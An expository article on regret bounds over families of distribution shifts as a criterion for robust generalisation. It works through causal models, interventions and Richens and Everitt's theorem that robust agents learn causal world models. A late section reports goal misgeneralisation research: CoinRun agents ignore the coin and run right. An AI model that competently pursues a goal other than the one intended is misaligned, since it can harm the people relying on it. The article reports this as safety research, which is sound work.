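# Regret bounds over families of distribution shifts as a criterion for robust generalisation

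## Regret, distribution shift and causal models

A regret bound over a family of distribution shifts is a standard for judging how well an agent copes with change. An agent here is anything that makes decisions in pursuit of a goal, such as a doctor, a firm that sets prices, an image classifier or a robot. It meets the standard if it does nearly as well as the best possible agent would in every one of a specified set of altered environments. The notion of regret, the gap between an agent's performance and the best possible, comes from decision theory, and the study of causation provides a precise way to describe the altered environments. The standard gained new importance in AI research when Richens and Everitt (2024) proved, in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, that an agent which meets it for a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment.

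### Policies, utility and regret

A policy is the rule by which an agent turns what it observes, and what anyone tells it, into a decision. The rule may involve chance, so in general a policy π gives a probability to each possible decision for each possible observation. Utility is a number that scores how things turn out. A reward in a game can serve as utility, and so can a prediction error with its sign reversed. Since outcomes are usually uncertain, what a policy earns is an average: its expected utility, EU(π), is the utility of each possible outcome times the probability of that outcome when the agent follows π, summed over all outcomes. If π* is a policy with the highest expected utility in some environment, then the regret of π in that environment is

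regret(π) = EU(π*) − EU(π).

Regret is therefore never negative, and it is zero exactly when no policy is better than the agent's. The best policy π* suits the environment's true probabilities, which the agent may not know, but it acts on only the observations the agent has. So a weather forecaster who makes the best possible use of today's readings has zero regret, even if it rains on a third of the days forecast to be dry.

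A medical example shows how regret varies with the probability of illness. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, considers a clinician who must choose between observing a patient and treating aggressively, without knowing whether the disease will develop. Suppose that treatment makes the disease milder but no less likely. Under observation, a patient who stays healthy scores 1 and one who falls ill scores 0. Under treatment, the scores are 0.8 and 0.6. The two options are then equally good when the probability of illness is 0.25. At a probability of 0.3, treatment is worth 0.74 and observation 0.70, so a clinician who chooses observation has a regret of 0.04. At 0.75, treatment is worth 0.65 and observation 0.25, so the same mistake has a regret of 0.40, ten times as large. Manski also notes that choosing the better option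 does not require knowing the exact probability, only whether it is above or below the threshold.

Regret as a decision criterion goes back to Savage (1951), *The Theory of Statistical Decision*, which began as a review of a book by the statistician Abraham Wald. Wald had proposed a rule for people who cannot assign probabilities to the unknown state of the world: choose the act whose largest expected loss, over all possible states, is smallest. Savage defined the loss of an act in a given state as the most one could have earned in that state minus what the act earns there. Later writers called this difference regret, and the rule that minimises its maximum became known as minimax regret. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, quotes Savage as calling the alternative of looking only at the worst absolute outcome "ultrapessimistic".

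*Econometrics For Decision Making* recounts an early objection by Herman Chernoff, who pointed out in 1954 that minimax regret can favour one of four options and then switch to another when an unattractive option is removed. This happens because regret compares each option with the best one available, so removing an option can change the regret of the others. Manski replies that this does not harm welfare, because the rule need never select a dominated option. Chernoff's objection has less force against a regret bound, which sets a standard for one policy and does not rank the alternatives. Even so, a regret figure means little unless one knows which other policies the agent could have followed.

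Regret has another meaning in online learning. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among actions and sees a reward each time. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, describe the difficulty as a balance between gathering information and taking the action that already looks promising. Cumulative regret is the total shortfall from the best action over all rounds. If the best action has an average reward of 0.7 and the agent spends its first 100 rounds on one that averages 0.3, its cumulative regret is 40. If it then switches permanently to the best action, the total stays at 40 while the average per round approaches zero. Cumulative regret thus measures the reward lost while learning by trial and error. The regret of a single policy in a single environment makes no allowance for learning. Richens and Everitt are interested in agents that must do well in a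 changed environment without retraining in it, so they count an initial run of bad decisions as a failure.

### Distribution shift

Much of machine learning theory assumes that the examples a system learns from and the examples it is later used on are drawn independently from the same probability distribution. Such examples are called "independent and identically distributed", or iid. This assumption is why developers can set aside part of their data, test the system on it, and take the score as an estimate of how the system will do in use.

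A distribution shift is a change, between training and use, in the process that generates the agent's data and outcomes. In the slides for a 2024 conference talk, Richens and Everitt give the example of a medical assistant trained on records of symptoms, treatments and confirmed diseases. The people in those records take painkillers when they feel ill, so painkiller use is a sign of illness. If a user takes painkillers all the time because a doctor prescribed them for recurring headaches, a system that relies on this pattern may diagnose a disease the user does not have. Testing on held-out records would not have revealed this problem, because those records come from the same population as the training records.

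In this story, only the way people come to take painkillers changes, while diseases produce symptoms as before. If most shifts alter only a few mechanisms, an agent that can tell the mechanisms apart may be able to carry over most of what it learned. Richens and Everitt therefore treat a shift as an outside change to some part of the process that generates the data, and call each resulting version of the environment a domain. Their examples include objects in new positions in an image, noisy inputs, and new starting conditions in a control problem.

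Some changes do not fit, such as shifts that introduce entirely new variables into the environment, and selection bias, where the way data are collected favours some cases over others. Richens and Everitt also set aside changes to the agent's objective, which they call task shifts. Their argument does not need a complete list of shifts, because they ask what follows if an agent can handle at least the ones that fit.

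### Causal models and interventions

Describing a change to one mechanism that leaves the others alone requires a notation that keeps the mechanisms separate, such as a causal graph. Each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect, with no directed cycles. A variable's direct causes are its parents, all the variables upstream of it are its ancestors, and all those downstream are its descendants.

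A Bayesian network combines a graph of this form with the probability of each variable given its parents. Multiplying these together yields the probability of any complete state of affairs:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | pa₁) × … × P(vₙ | paₙ),

where paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of variable Vᵢ. Take two variables, X and Y, each of which is either 0 or 1, with an arrow from X to Y. Let X be 0 half of the time, and let

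P(Y=0 | X=0) = 0.7 and P(Y=0 | X=1) = 0.1.

X and Y are both 0 with probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, and X is 1 and Y is 0 with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The total probability that Y is 0 is therefore 0.35 + 0.05 = 0.40.

Nothing so far makes the network causal. The same four joint probabilities can also come from a network whose arrow runs from Y to X, and data gathered by watching would fit either. The difference lies in interventions. An intervention is an outside change to how a variable gets its value, and the notation do(X=x) stands for the case in which someone fixes X at the value x regardless of its usual causes. A Bayesian network is causal if the following rule, the truncated factorisation formula, gives the correct result for every such intervention:

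P(v | do(x)) = the product of P(vᵢ | paᵢ) over all variables outside X, if v agrees with x, and 0 otherwise.

The rule removes the factors for the variables that someone has set and keeps all the other factors unchanged. In the example, suppose someone forces Y to be 0. This removes the factor for Y but keeps the factor for X, so X is still 0 with probability 0.5, because changing an effect does not change its cause. Observing that Y is 0, by contrast, raises the probability that X is 0 to 0.35/0.40, or 0.875. If someone instead sets X to 0, the factor for Y remains, and Y is 0 with probability 0.7. Observing that X is 0 gives the same probability here because nothing else influences both variables.

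When treatment and outcome share a common cause, the difference between observing a treatment and intervening to give it can reverse a decision. Park and Lee describe a clinic with two treatments, 0 and 1, in which physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. Recovery depends on both age and treatment. With one choice of the numbers in their model, the youngest 40 per cent of all patients would recover under treatment 0, and only the youngest 20 per cent under treatment 1. Treatment 1 nevertheless looks better in the clinic's records, because nobody who received treatment 0 recovered, all of them being old, while a quarter of those who received treatment 1 did. An analyst who relies on these records would recommend treatment 1 for all and achieve a recovery rate of 0.2 where 0.4 was possible. If utility is 1 for a recovery and 0 otherwise,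 that is a regret of 0.2, and more records of the same kind would not reduce it. Age is a common cause of treatment and recovery, and a network that omits it will give wrong predictions of the effects of interventions. For this reason Richens and Everitt assume that the variables describing an environment include all common causes, although the agent need not be able to observe them.

Throughout, a causal model means a causal Bayesian network, which consists of a graph and the probability of each variable given its direct causes. The simplest intervention on such a model fixes a variable at a constant value, while a soft intervention gives it a new conditional distribution. The theorems about robust agents use a restricted class called local interventions, which remap the values of one variable using a function of that variable alone, and random mixtures of these interventions.

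The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of this theory, sorts questions about a system into three levels. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, names them as follows:

- Association concerns what seeing one thing tells us about another, as when a customer's purchase of toothpaste makes a purchase of floss more likely.
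- Intervention concerns what will happen if we act, for instance whether a headache will go away if we take an aspirin.
- Counterfactuals concern what would have happened had we acted differently, for instance whether the headache would have gone away without the aspirin.

Answers at a higher level determine the answers at the levels below, but *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) notes that the reverse does not hold in general. For example, the clinic's records answer every question about the association between treatment and recovery, but they do not determine which treatment works better. A causal Bayesian network answers questions at the first two levels, which are the levels relevant to distribution shifts and regret bounds.

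### Decisions inside a causal model

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph that includes an agent. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to work out what a system trained for a given objective has reason to respond to or influence. The diagrams have three kinds of variable. Chance variables make up the environment and follow fixed probabilities. The utility variable is a function of its parents. The decision variable has no probabilities until the agent adopts a policy, which supplies them. Arrows into the decision variable show what the agent can observe when it decides.

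Two examples from the same work illustrate the difference between unmediated and mediated tasks. In the first, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The utility depends on the prediction and the student's actual grade, and in the diagram the prediction has no effect on the grade. This task is unmediated, which formally means that no variable is both a descendant of the decision and an ancestor of the utility. In the second example, a system chooses posts to show to a user and earns utility from clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by shifting the user's opinions. This task is mediated because the agent's decision affects its utility by changing the environment. Richens and Everitt count standard classification and regression as unmediated and most control problems as mediated, and their 2024 theorems cover only unmediated tasks. Whether a task is mediated depends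 on how the system is used as well as on how it works. If applicants learned their predicted grades and some stopped studying as a result, grade prediction would become a mediated task.

Adding a decision and a utility turns the network of X and Y into a decision task. An agent that sees neither X nor Y chooses D, either 0 or 1, as its guess for Y. Its utility is 1 if D = Y and 0 otherwise. The diagram has an arrow from X to Y and arrows from Y and D into the utility, so the task is unmediated and X affects the utility only through Y. Richens and Everitt explain their proof using a task that also has one binary decision and two hidden binary variables.

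Since the agent observes nothing, its policy in any one domain is the probability with which it names 0. In the original environment, Y is 0 with probability 0.4, so naming 1 has an expected utility of 0.6 and naming 0 has 0.4. An agent that always names 1 therefore has zero regret, although it is wrong four times in ten. Now suppose an intervention fixes X at 0. By the truncated factorisation formula, Y is 0 with probability 0.7, so the best policy is to name 0, with an expected utility of 0.7. An agent that still names 1 has an expected utility of 0.3, so its regret in this domain is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

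## What it means to bound regret over a family of shifts

In the guessing task, an agent that always names 1 has no regret in the original environment and a regret of 0.4 once someone fixes X at 0. A regret bound over a family of shifts judges the agent by the larger figure. Let Σ be a set of shifts, and let EU_σ(π) be the expected utility of policy π in the domain that shift σ produces. The agent may follow a different policy π_σ in each domain. It satisfies the regret bound δ over Σ if, for every σ in Σ,

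EU_σ(π_σ) ≥ EU_σ(π*_σ) − δ,

where π*_σ is a best policy for that domain. If Σ contains only the unchanged environment and do(X=0), the agent that always names 1 satisfies the bound for δ = 0.4 and for no smaller number. Adding do(X=1) makes no difference, because 1 is the best guess there too. Adding do(Y=0) raises the figure to 1. A larger family can never make the bound easier to satisfy, so a value of δ means little until one knows what Σ contains.

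The formula also does not specify how to measure the shortfall, what the agent knows about the shift, or whether the agent may retrain in the new domain.

### Measuring the shortfall

The condition above measures regret as a difference in utility, so it depends on the units. Counting a firm's profit in cents instead of dollars multiplies its regret by 100. Richens and Everitt therefore rescale utility so that the worst possible outcome scores 0 and the best scores 1. This does not change which policies are best. Every agent then satisfies a bound of δ = 1, and only an optimal agent satisfies δ = 0.

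Regret can also be measured as a fraction of the optimum. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. They require the agent's probability of reaching each goal to be at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable probability. This measure differs most from the absolute difference when even the best policy usually fails. If the best policy reaches a goal one time in twenty and the agent never reaches it, regret is only 0.05 as a difference but 1 as a fraction of the optimum.

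The fraction's weakness is that it depends on where the utility scale puts its zero. Under do(X=0), the agent that names 1 earns 0.3 where 0.7 was possible, a shortfall of 57 per cent. Adding 1 to every utility makes these figures 1.3 and 1.7, which cuts the shortfall to 24 per cent even though the decision problem is the same and the difference is still 0.4. A fraction therefore suits probabilities of success, which have a natural zero, better than utilities in general.

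When the agent observes something before it decides, the condition also averages over observations. Suppose one patient in a hundred has a certain symptom, and a doctor makes the worst possible decision for those patients and the best decision for everyone else. The doctor's regret is at most 0.01, though it may be as high as 1 for the patients with the symptom. *Proof Explained for Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes this condition from a uniform one, under which regret is at most δ after every observation. According to the commentary, Richens and Everitt's proof for near-optimal agents implicitly assumes the uniform version. Averaging over domains or tasks would relax the condition further. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) uses average regret of this kind.

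### Local and mixed interventions

Richens and Everitt build Σ from local interventions. A local intervention on a variable V applies a function f to whatever value V would otherwise have taken, and f depends on nothing else. The new probability of a value v is the total old probability of all the values that f turns into v:

P(v | pa; σ) = the sum of P(v′ | pa) over all v′ with f(v′) = v.

If f is constant, this is do(V=v). If f adds a fixed amount to a number, the shift is a translation, such as moving an object ten pixels to the left in every image. If f swaps 0 and 1, it negates a binary variable. Negating Y in the guessing task changes P(Y=0 | X=0) from 0.7 to 0.3 and P(Y=0 | X=1) from 0.1 to 0.9, so Y is 0 with probability 0.6 overall.

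After this negation Y still depends on X, whereas fixing Y would have removed that dependence. *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) illustrates this with a coin and two dice. Someone tosses the coin, then throws a six-sided die after heads or a twelve-sided die after tails. The intervention adds one to the result, except that a 12 becomes a 1. A result of 4 now has a probability of 1/12 after tails but 1/8 overall, so the result still carries information about the coin.

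Soft interventions, which can give a variable any new conditional distribution, would make a broader family, but some of them make sense only for certain graphs. Making Y depend on X is harmless if X causes Y but creates a cycle if Y causes X. Listing the permitted soft interventions therefore requires knowing something about the direction of the arrows. Richens and Everitt want to prove that a robust agent has learned the graph, so they need a family that can be defined without knowing the graph, such as local interventions, which are compatible with every graph.

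A single local intervention can do only so much. Ceriscioli and Mohan point out that none can turn a coin that always lands heads into a fair one, because f must send heads to one definite result. A mixed intervention σ* overcomes this by applying one of several interventions σ₁, σ₂, … at random, with probabilities p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1:

P(v | σ*) = p₁P(v | σ₁) + p₂P(v | σ₂) + …

Fixing the coin at heads with probability 2/3 and at tails with probability 1/3 makes it land heads two-thirds of the time. Adding random noise to a measurement is a mixture of translations. The interventions in a mixture may also act on different variables. If someone applies do(X=0) half the time and do(Y=1) the other half, Y is 0 with probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35.

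This makes the family very large. A binary variable has four local interventions, counting the one that leaves it alone, so ten binary variables have more than a million combinations even without mixing. Richens and Everitt note that with mixing, the family includes interventions that produce every possible joint distribution of the environment's variables. To produce a given distribution, one fixes all the variables at once, choosing each combination of values with its probability under that distribution.

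An agent that knows about a shift nevertheless needs little other knowledge if the shift fixes everything. If the agent learns that someone has fixed Y at 0, it can name 0 without knowing anything else about the environment. It needs to know more when a shift leaves some mechanism running. To respond well to do(X=0), the agent has to know that Y is then more likely to be 0 than 1, which the description of the shift does not include.

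### Masking and excluded shifts

Richens and Everitt also include masking in the family, their term for when the agent loses some or all of its inputs, as when a doctor must decide without the usual test results. Masking removes arrows into the decision and leaves the environment unchanged, so it does not fit the formula above, but they still count it as a local intervention. Fixing the observed variable at a constant would also deprive the agent of information, but it would change everything else the variable influences.

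*Proof Explained for Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* explains why masking is included. The proof compares a domain of interest with one in which the variables that determine utility are set to chosen values, and those values might contradict what the agent observes. Masking removes the conflict by hiding the observations, but it requires the stronger assumption that the agent does nearly as well as possible with any subset of its usual inputs.

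The family leaves out new variables, selection bias, changed objectives and shifts that interfere with the decision itself. A causal graph represents selection bias with an extra variable for whether a case enters the data. If only cases in which X and Y are equal reach the guessing agent, Y is 0 with probability 0.35/(0.35 + 0.45), or about 0.44, even though the processes that generate X and Y are unchanged. Richens and Everitt also assume that the utility function is known.

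A mixed intervention could produce the same distribution of X and Y, so the exclusion is less clear-cut than it looks. But a description of the mixture gives the agent the new probabilities directly, while a description of the filter helps only if the agent knows the old ones. An agent that doesn't know them could respond perfectly to the mixture and badly to the filter.

### Domain dependence

In some tasks even an enormous family of shifts tests nothing. Change the guessing task so that naming 1 always earns 1 and naming 0 always earns 0, whatever the value of Y. An agent that always names 1 now has zero regret under every shift, without having learned anything about X or Y. The same happens in the original task if the agent can see Y before it guesses, because it only has to repeat what it sees. (Masking Y would restore the difficulty.)

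Richens and Everitt rule out such cases by assuming what they call domain dependence, which means that at least two distributions of the environment's variables share no optimal policy. Ceriscioli and Mohan explain that without this assumption, an agent needs no causal model to be robust. For unmediated tasks, Richens and Everitt show that domain dependence implies that no single decision is best in every state of the environment and that the decision is a direct cause of utility.

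The assumption is weak because two suitable distributions are enough to satisfy it. The guessing task satisfies it because the best guesses under do(Y=0) and do(Y=1) are opposite, although many other shifts leave the best guess unchanged. Negating X, for example, has no effect because X was already equally likely to be 0 or 1.

### What the agent knows about the shift

Since the best decision differs between domains, the agent's regret depends on whether it can tell which domain it is in. Suppose first that it cannot, so it must use one fixed policy everywhere. In the guessing task, this means the agent guesses 0 with some fixed probability p. Its regret is 1 − p under do(Y=0) and p under do(Y=1). These add up to 1, so whatever p is, the regret is at least 0.5 in one of the two domains.

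The table compares two fixed policies, one that always names 1 and one that guesses by tossing a fair coin.

| Domain | Probability that Y is 0 | Best guess | Regret of always naming 1 | Regret of tossing a coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.40 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| do(X=0) | 0.70 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| do(X=1) | 0.10 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Y negated | 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| do(X=0) or do(Y=1), half each | 0.35 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 |
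| do(Y=0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| do(Y=1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5, the lowest regret bound possible for a fixed policy, without using any information about the environment. An agent that knows the causal model and learns which shift has occurred can make the best guess in every row and have zero regret. A tight bound over this family therefore requires information about the shift.

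Richens and Everitt supply that information by definition. They represent the agent as a policy oracle, a map from each shift σ in Σ to the policy π_σ that the agent would follow in the shifted domain. In computer science, an oracle is a device that returns answers to queries, with its inner workings left unspecified. The policy oracle is δ-optimal if the policies it returns satisfy the regret bound δ.

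Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, adopt the policy oracle as their definition of an agent, and call an agent "robustly capable" if its policy is optimal under every shift. Their example is an AI system that answers questions about the weather using reports from a measuring station. The system learns that the station's wind gauge has jammed and now always shows no wind. If its utility depends on the actual weather, a robustly capable system stops repeating the reading and instead estimates the wind from the other measurements, or from how windy the place usually is.

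In practice, agents often have to work out what has changed. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, commonly call the feature that distinguishes one domain from another the "context". In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025), the context is hidden and fixed throughout an episode, and the agent infers it from its past observations and actions. The method in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) can evaluate a policy under a specified shift, or plan in an unknown domain by assigning probabilities to combinations of states and domains.

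*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of uniform regret bound to agents that never receive σ and have to rely on memory. Such an agent can follow a single rule and still behave differently in different domains, because the rule can depend on everything the agent has seen so far. The guessing agent sees nothing, so it cannot do this. When its policy oracle returns different guesses under do(Y=0) and do(Y=1), the information about the shift reaches it by a route that is not in the causal graph.

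### Retraining

A policy oracle specifies which policy the agent ends up with in each domain, but not how the agent got there. Richens and Everitt chose this definition so that it would cover several kinds of learning, including domain adaptation, where the learner receives some data from the new domain, and domain generalisation, where it typically receives none. The definition would even allow an agent to practise in the new domain for a year before anyone measured its regret.

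Richens and Everitt's conclusions about agents assume that the agent gets no practice in the changed environment. It may use only what it knows about the environment and about the change. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reviews this zero-shot setting.

Richens and Everitt illustrate this with a doctor who assesses patients' risk and moves to a ward where everyone has received a certain treatment. The treatment cures some diseases and has side effects, both with some randomness, so the doctor faces a known mixed intervention on variables that the doctor cannot directly observe. The doctor cannot make random decisions and watch what happens to the patients. To assess the new patients well, the doctor must already know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms.

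If the doctor could experiment freely, good decisions on the new ward would reveal little about what the doctor knew on arrival. Richens and Everitt's mathematics would still apply, but the conclusion would be that the training data, meaning the original data plus the data from all the new domains, must determine the causal model. The result concerns knowledge the agent had before the shift only because the agent is not allowed to retrain.

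### Known shifts as the easier case

Although it may look unrealistic to tell an agent exactly what has changed, Richens and Everitt argue that this assumption makes their conclusion stronger, because adapting to known shifts is easier than adapting to unknown ones. An agent that satisfies the regret bound without receiving σ could be given σ as an extra input and ignore it. It would behave as before and still satisfy the bound, and their theorems would now apply to it. It must therefore also have any knowledge that every agent needs to handle known shifts.

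The logic is sound, but for the full family of shifts it covers fewer agents than one might expect. In the guessing task, no agent without information about the shift can satisfy a regret bound below 0.5, so the argument applies to no agents at tighter bounds. A similar limit exists in every task with domain dependence. The full family includes shifts that mask all of the agent's inputs and fix the environment's variables at any chosen values. An agent that knows nothing about the shift must respond to all of these in the same way. Since no decision is best in every state, its regret exceeds some positive minimum in at least one of these domains. Only agents with some source of information about the shift can satisfy a bound below that minimum.

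Richens and Everitt also consider agents that infer the shift and act on that inference. The theorems apply to these agents if the resulting policies satisfy the bound. The evidence for the inference must then come from a source that masking does not affect, such as earlier experience in the same domain, and while the agent gathers that experience it has to act without knowing what has changed. Such an agent may well satisfy a regret bound only for a smaller family, or only after an initial period. Theorems that assume the bound for the full family from the first decision do not apply to an agent that satisfies only these weaker bounds.

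Any condition necessary for bounding regret under known shifts is also necessary under unknown ones, but a sufficient condition may no longer be enough when the agent has to discover the shift. If the guessing agent has the complete causal model, with exact probabilities, but is told only that someone has fixed Y, it still cannot guarantee a regret below 0.5, because the model does not contain the value chosen for Y.

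A task can be "easier" in this sense without being easier to learn. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a comparison by Benjamins and colleagues between agents that had direct access to the context and agents that trained on a range of contexts without seeing which one they were in. Direct access did not always help. This is compatible with Richens and Everitt's argument that a good policy remains available when the agent receives more information, because a particular training method may not find that policy, and an additional input can make the search harder.

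## Why good performance on the training distribution does not give the bound

An agent can be optimal in its training environment and still have large regret in other domains. The usual guarantees of machine learning do not rule this out, because they concern a single distribution.

In supervised learning, a system learns to predict Y from X using labelled examples. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, describe the aim as finding a predictor f with a low population risk, which is its average loss over the distribution P that the examples come from:

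R_P(f) = E_P[loss(f(X), Y)].

Since the learner does not know P, it minimises the average loss on its training examples instead. A standard generalisation guarantee says that, with high probability over the draw of those examples, the learned predictor f̂ satisfies

R_P(f̂) ≤ R_P(f*) + ε,

where f* is the predictor with the lowest risk under P among those the learner can choose from, and ε shrinks as the number of examples grows. The difference between the two risks is called the excess risk.

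If utility is the loss with its sign reversed, and f* is the best policy of all, then excess risk is simply regret under P. The guarantee is therefore a regret bound over a family with one member, the unchanged environment. It lacks the quantifier "for every σ in Σ". The phrase "with high probability" does not fill the gap, because it covers bad luck in drawing examples from P and not changes to P itself. (A limit on worst-case loss does cover many domains, but it ignores how well the best policy could do in each.)

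Some shifts raise regret by making rare cases common. If the doctor mishandles a single rare symptom, an outbreak that gave every patient that symptom could raise regret from 0.01 to 1. More training data would help here, as long as the right decision for that symptom stays the same. Other shifts change what an observation indicates about the outcome, so even an agent that responds perfectly to every observation in training can fail.

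### A flipped feature

Let X and Y each be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let them agree 90 per cent of the time. An agent sees X and predicts Y, and it receives a utility of 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. The best policy is to copy X, which is right 90 per cent of the time.

Two causal models fit these data equally well. In one, X causes Y. X is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Y takes the same value as X with probability 0.9. In the other, Y causes X in the same way. Both models give a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 to each of the two cases in which X and Y agree, and 0.05 to each of the other two. Y might be whether a lamp is on, in which case X could be the position of its unreliable switch in the first model and the reading of an unreliable light sensor in the second.

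Now a local intervention flips X, swapping 0 and 1. If X is the switch, the lamp responds to the new position, so copying X is still right 90 per cent of the time and still optimal. If X is the sensor, reversing its reading does not affect the lamp, so copying X is right only 10 per cent of the time. Predicting the opposite of X would be right 90 per cent of the time, so copying has a regret of 0.8.

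| Policy | Accuracy before the flip | Regret after the flip if X causes Y | Regret after the flip if Y causes X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy X | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Predict the opposite of X | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Telling the agent about the flip does not solve the problem. Two agents that both copy X in training have identical scores. If, on learning of the flip, one keeps copying X and the other switches to predicting the opposite, one has zero regret and the other has a regret of 0.8, but the training data can't be used to tell which is which. An agent that copies X with probability p after the flip has a regret of 0.8(1 − p) if X causes Y and 0.8p if Y causes X. These add up to 0.8, so at least one of them is 0.4 or more. An agent that doesn't know the causal direction therefore can't guarantee a regret below 0.4, which is the regret of the coin toss.

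A policy with a higher training score can do worse after a shift. Copying scores 0.4 more than the coin toss before the flip but, if Y causes X, 0.4 less afterwards. More examples from the same distribution would not help, because identifying the causal direction generally requires further assumptions or data from other domains, as Richens and Everitt note.

### Equal scores in practice

Benchmarks rarely report regret because nobody knows how accurate the best possible policy would be in the new domain. But this unknown figure cancels out when we compare two systems in the same domain. The difference in their accuracy equals the difference in their regret, so the weaker system's regret is at least that large.

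*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares six training runs of one speech recognition model that differed only in their random seed. On held-out recordings from the training domain, their word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points. The worst version therefore had a regret of at least 8.57 points on Common Voice, despite scoring almost the same as the others in the training domain. A model with a decoder four times as large showed the same pattern over three seeds, with a range of 0.06 points in the training domain and 2.66 points on Common Voice.

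Researchers call this underspecification, meaning that the training task does not determine how the system will behave elsewhere. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), changing a network's initial weights or the order of its training examples did not affect accuracy on the training distribution but could change accuracy on shifted data, often by at least 10 per cent and in the most extreme case by more than 90 per cent. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) concludes that because two runs of the same model can differ this way, researchers in medical imaging need stronger evidence to declare one model better than another.

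### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, the training data can also leave open which goal the agent will pursue. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels with the coin always at the far right, so moving right and seeking the coin earned the same reward. When they then placed the coin at random positions, the agents still avoided the enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

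Moving the coin is a local intervention on its position, and the agent sees the game screen, so it needs no separate description of the shift. If utility is 1 for collecting the coin and 0 otherwise, an agent that runs past a coin it could reach has a regret of 1 on that level. An agent that dies at the first obstacle has the same regret, so a regret bound excludes both failures without distinguishing between them. Langosco and colleagues argue that the difference matters for safety, because an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal, a failure they call goal misgeneralisation, can do more harm than an incompetent one.

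A further test supported the view that the agents had learned to move right. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level passable, the agent went through and kept going all 114 times it reached the wall.

Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. On this mixture, an agent that ignores the coin loses at most 2 per cent of the available reward, so policies with nearly equal training scores can differ widely in regret once the coin moves. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect coins placed anywhere. However, when Langosco and colleagues varied the position of a piece of cheese within the upper right corner of a maze, the agent continued to rely on location until the region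 was quite large.

In another maze experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Training had never separated colour from shape, so the preference must have come from the agent's inductive biases, which are whatever makes a learner favour one generalisation over others that fit its training data equally well. The agent's regret in this test is unclear, because the training reward does not specify whether colour or shape matters. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies such preferences more systematically, by training agents to pursue one or two coloured shapes and recording which object they choose when two appear together. The aim is to predict the choice from the agent's training history.

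### How well training accuracy predicts accuracy under shift

Despite the failures described so far, accuracy on the training distribution is a good guide to performance elsewhere in many benchmarks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found early evidence of this when they built DomainBed, a test suite for methods designed to cope with distribution shift. It contains seven image datasets, each divided into domains, such as photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object. They trained 45,900 neural networks, each on all but one of a dataset's domains, and tested each on the domain left out. Ordinary training, which minimises the average loss over all training examples, reached an average accuracy of 67.0 per cent when they chose each method's settings using held-out data from the training domains. The best of eight specialised methods reached 67.2. With two other ways of choosing the settings, no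 specialised method beat ordinary training by more than a percentage point.

Methods with equal accuracy have equal regret, but that regret may still be high. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wonder whether ordinary training is as good as possible or merely as bad as the alternatives. Their results on Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in which the relation between colour and label differs across domains, partly answer this. Invariant risk minimisation scored 51.8 per cent, barely better than guessing, when they chose its settings by accuracy in the training domains, and 70.2 per cent when they chose them by accuracy in the test domain. Selecting by training-domain accuracy therefore missed much better networks, and the networks it selected had a regret of at least 18 points, averaged over the test domains.

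In 2021, Miller and colleagues compared many models across several datasets and found that those with higher accuracy on the training distribution also tended to have higher accuracy on shifted data, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". Something similar holds for language models. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026), loss on the training distribution predicted loss on shifted data (computer code) better than any of several geometric measures of a model's internals. But such a correlation only describes how models rank within a domain. All of the models could have high regret there, and the ranking could reverse in another domain.

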